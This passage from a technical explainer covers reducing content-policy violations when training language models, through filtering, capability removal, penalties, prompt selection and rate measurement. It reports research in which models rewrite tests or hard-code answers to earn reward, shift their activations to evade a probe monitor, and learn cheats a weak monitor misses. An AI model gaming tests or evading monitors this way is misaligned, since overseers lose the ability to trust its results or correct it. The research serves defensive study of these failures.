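The evidence on whether filtering changes a model's tendencies is mixed. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but they combined filtering with rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and tags on unsafe passages, so it is unknown how much filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from that project and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found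 that models pretrained on toxic text wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to detoxify later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than only removing discussion of misbehaving ones.

A filter can remove single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off and works better as models grow. However, its classifier selects tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not always the tokens that build the dangerous skill.

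### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered the data for later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Its launch post describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rising steadily during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training (the stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

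Moonshot then ran an in-house test in which an agent receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to take control of the program through a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The removals undid about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3.

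These scores measure what the model can do when it tries, not how often it violates a content policy. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for an attack on someone else's software, and the model tries to help with a tenth of them. If the policy forbids any attempt, both versions have a violation rate of 0.1%. If only working exploits count as violations, and users' requests are as hard as the test, the rate falls from 0.091% to 0.081%. Training the model to refuse half of the requests it now accepts would halve the rate under either rule.

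Limiting capability makes more sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user can train it to stop refusing, though 81% is a high score even then.

### A few bad demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning and often uses responses from a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few of those responses cheat. The task was an arithmetic puzzle, and the model could pass either by solving it or by rewriting the test code. This kind of cheating is not a content violation, but it raises the same problem because it earns reward even though training should not encourage it.

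Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers commonly do, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were cheats. After supervised training, the cheating rate was still near zero, even in the models where it later rose. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 96% for some models in the final evaluation. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on the same demonstrations, stayed near zero throughout.

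The share of bad examples is therefore a poor predictor of the final rate, and its effect differs between models. In a separate experiment with 2,000 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B settled at a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the demonstrations were cheats, and at about 45% or more when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, and a larger share of cheats only made it reach that rate sooner.

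Removing every cheat from the demonstrations before supervised training kept the cheating rate near zero during reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model, and gave the best performance on the real task. Removing them all required an exact check of every demonstration. A content-policy judge would leave some violations in the data, and the smallest non-zero share of cheats tested in these experiments was 1.2%.

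### Keeping only the responses that pass

A developer can also sample responses from the model, discard those that the judge flags and train on the rest. Suppose 2% of responses are violations and the judge misses 5% of those. Of 100,000 responses, 2,000 are violations, and the judge misses 100 of them. If the judge raises no false alarms, 98,100 responses remain, and 0.102% of them are violations.

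Filtering may not bring the model to the limit, because 0.102% is the violation rate of the training data. A model trained on the kept responses matches that rate only if it learns their distribution exactly. The training signal for this is weak because the kept responses differ from the model's existing output by a KL divergence of only about 0.016 nats per response. A short round of fine-tuning may therefore leave the model's violation rate much closer to 2%.

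Some prompts are also much worse than the average. If 90% of the responses to a prompt are violations, the filter misses violations amounting to 4.5% of all responses and keeps the 10% that are harmless, so 31% of the kept responses are violations. A model that imitated them perfectly would still break the content policy at that rate on that prompt.

If the judge's misses are random, repeating the process once would lower the rate from 0.1% to about 0.005%. But if the judge always misses the same subtle kind of violation, the rate stays at 0.1% no matter how many rounds follow.

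Any later reinforcement learning can undo the gain. If a violation earns Δ = 0.3 more reward and the KL weight is β = 0.05, as before, training without a penalty for violations multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(Δ/β) = e⁶, or about 400. A model that starts with a violation rate of 0.102% would end at 29%.

The outcome also depends on what the model generalises from one prompt to another. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the share of cheats rose from 5.1% to 100% as the conditions changed when all prompts used a single model, while separate models for each prompt stayed below their starting level. A stronger KL penalty pulled the single model back towards the original model's mix of accepted answers. In some conditions, that mix was worse than the one training would have produced without the penalty.

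### Dropping a violation or penalising it

Training software can drop flagged responses from each update instead of penalising them. In the earlier GRPO example, the one flagged response in a group of eight got a score of −2.65. If the software drops that response, the remaining seven rewards are equal, so their scores are all zero and the group has no effect.

When the kept rewards differ, the group changes the model but still doesn't directly train it against the violation. In a simplified model with a separate logit (the number that becomes a probability) for each response, the dropped response's logit doesn't move, because the kept responses' scores add up to zero. Supervised training on the kept responses does lower that logit a little, because it raises the probability of each kept response at the expense of all the others.

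When the judge misses some violations, dropping flagged responses is riskier than penalizing them. Suppose a violation earns Δ more reward than a harmless response, and the judge misses 5% of violations at random. If the violations it catches are dropped, only the missed ones affect training, and they push the model towards violations. If each caught violation instead receives a penalty λ, the average gain from a violation is Δ − 0.95λ, so any λ above about 1.05Δ pushes the model away from violations.

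Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two approaches in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that tests its code. Each step used 16 prompts with 16 responses each, and each experiment had ten runs. A run failed if cheats outnumbered correct solutions at any point in training, or if the answers degenerated.

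Wong and colleagues classify dropping as the intervention that gives the model the least signal about the monitor. In general, fewer runs failed when the signal was stronger. Dropping gave no benefit with a language-model judge.

Dropping flagged responses had one advantage over penalising them when the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Under a penalty, the model learned to shift its activations so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Dropping the responses prevented this shift, although the model still found cheats that the probe had never detected. Weak penalties barely reduced cheating. The strongest penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, scaled by the probe's score, and it made 40% of runs degenerate into wrong answers.

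Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping for probes. In a second task, where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses about their illnesses, dropping was one of several changes that together reduced this behaviour to the level seen in training without the loophole. In a third task, about invented facts in biographies, dropping made results slightly worse.

A penalty can fail when the judge's misses follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising the cheats that a weak monitor could detect led models to cheat at a high rate in ways the monitor could not detect. Filtering out the detectable cheats would not reward honest answers over undetectable cheats either, so both methods need a judge whose misses are hard to learn.

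In the puzzle experiments, Khalifa and colleagues also tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, subtracted from the reward of 1 that a cheat earned. Each penalty brought cheating below 20% in the model that had learned from contaminated demonstrations, while performance on the real task kept improving. However, 20% is still 200 times the limit, and software could detect every cheat by checking whether the model had changed the files, which is much easier than judging a response against a content policy.

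When the limit is 0.001, dropping examples that violate the policy suits supervised data better than reinforcement learning, because the developer can check each supervised example carefully once. During reinforcement learning, violations are so rare that dropping them removes most of the information about what to avoid.

### Training on more risky prompts

A developer can get more of that information by choosing prompts that often produce violations. GRPO needs groups that mix violations with harmless responses, so one method is to sample a few responses to each candidate prompt and keep the prompts that produce both. Han's set of harmful training prompts came from this kind of search, which kept 130 of 598 candidates. The table shows how likely a prompt is to pass this filter.

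| Per-prompt violation rate | Mixed results in 4 responses | Mixed results in 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 8% | 28% | 49% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% |

In the example traffic, where 1% of prompts are risky, a search through 10,000 prompts with eight responses each would keep about 49 risky prompts and 16 ordinary ones. The violation rate on this set would be about 6%, so a batch of 512 responses would contain about 31 violations instead of 0.5. The search requires generating 80,000 responses, but training can reuse the prompts.

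Keeping only prompts that produce both compliant and violating responses discards most prompts on which the model nearly always breaks the content policy. Those prompts need another training signal, such as supervised examples of safe answers. The selected prompts also stop giving mixed results as training succeeds. Once a prompt's violation rate has fallen from 8% to 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight responses is mixed, so the developer has to search for prompts again with the current model.

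### Recovering the rate over traffic

A set of prompts chosen by their results cannot measure the violation rate over traffic, even with the traffic weights described earlier. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 1,000 has a violation rate of 20% and the others almost never produce a violation. The average for ordinary prompts is still 0.02%, but the ordinary prompts that pass the search are nearly all of the 20% kind. Weighting each group by its share of traffic would then give

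0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.9%,

about 200 times the true rate. In principle, the developer could divide by each prompt's chance of passing the search. That chance depends on the per-prompt violation rate, which is unknown, and the division fails for any prompt that could never pass.

The remedy is to train on the selected prompts and measure the rate on a separate sample. Stratified sampling makes that measurement cheaper. The developer sorts prompts into groups by features known in advance, such as topic or language, draws at random within each group and weights the results by traffic share. For a fixed number of responses, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to

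w · √(p(1 − p)),

where w is the group's share of the traffic and p its violation rate. In the example, risky prompts should make up about 16% of the sample. The traffic rate can then be measured to within a relative error of 10% with about 28,000 responses, compared with 100,000 from plain sampling. The violation rates in the formula have to come from an earlier sample. Poor guesses make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

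Red-team prompts, which people or other models write to make a model misbehave, are useful for training but have no obvious traffic weight. A new attack may never appear in real use, or it may spread to thousands of users within a week. The simplest approach is to put these prompts in a separate group with its own limit and exclude them from the estimate of the violation rate in traffic.

Training mostly on risky prompts can also cause over-refusal, so the mixture needs harmless prompts too. Han took all of these from a collection of queries that look dangerous but are harmless.

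The difficulty of the remaining tasks also affects whether a model learns to cheat. When Wong and colleagues trained a model without a monitor on hard programming problems, 20% of which it could solve at the start, it learned to cheat in all ten runs. On an easier set, where it could solve 49% at the start, it learned to cheat in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later. A model has less to gain from cheating when it can often earn the reward by solving the task. For a content policy, this favours including risky prompts that have a good harmless answer.

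### Leaving risky prompts out

A developer might instead remove risky prompts from reinforcement learning, so that the model never earns reward for a violation on them. Training then doesn't correct the model on risky prompts either, but updates on other prompts can still change how it answers them. Suppose training on ordinary prompts makes a model more likely to comply and raises its violation rate on risky prompts from 8% to 12%. The violation rate over traffic rises from 0.10% to 0.14%, but the rate in the training batches stays at 0.02% because they contain no risky prompts.

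Harmless data can weaken safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab used deliberately poisoned data in their own experiments, but they note that benign fine-tuning data caused the same problem in earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, and the models again answered questions about dangerous biology. This did not happen to models pretrained on filtered data, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

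Bad behaviour learned in narrow training can also carry over to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The model had cheated on the puzzles by overwriting the test, but on HumanEval it wrote programs that hard-coded the expected answers to the visible examples. Penalising cheats on the puzzles lowered the HumanEval figure to as little as 15%.

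These percentages are approximate because a language model identified the cheats on HumanEval, and its agreement with people was only moderate to substantial. Khalifa and colleagues also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that is more relevant to content policies. Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users, although that training had involved only code.
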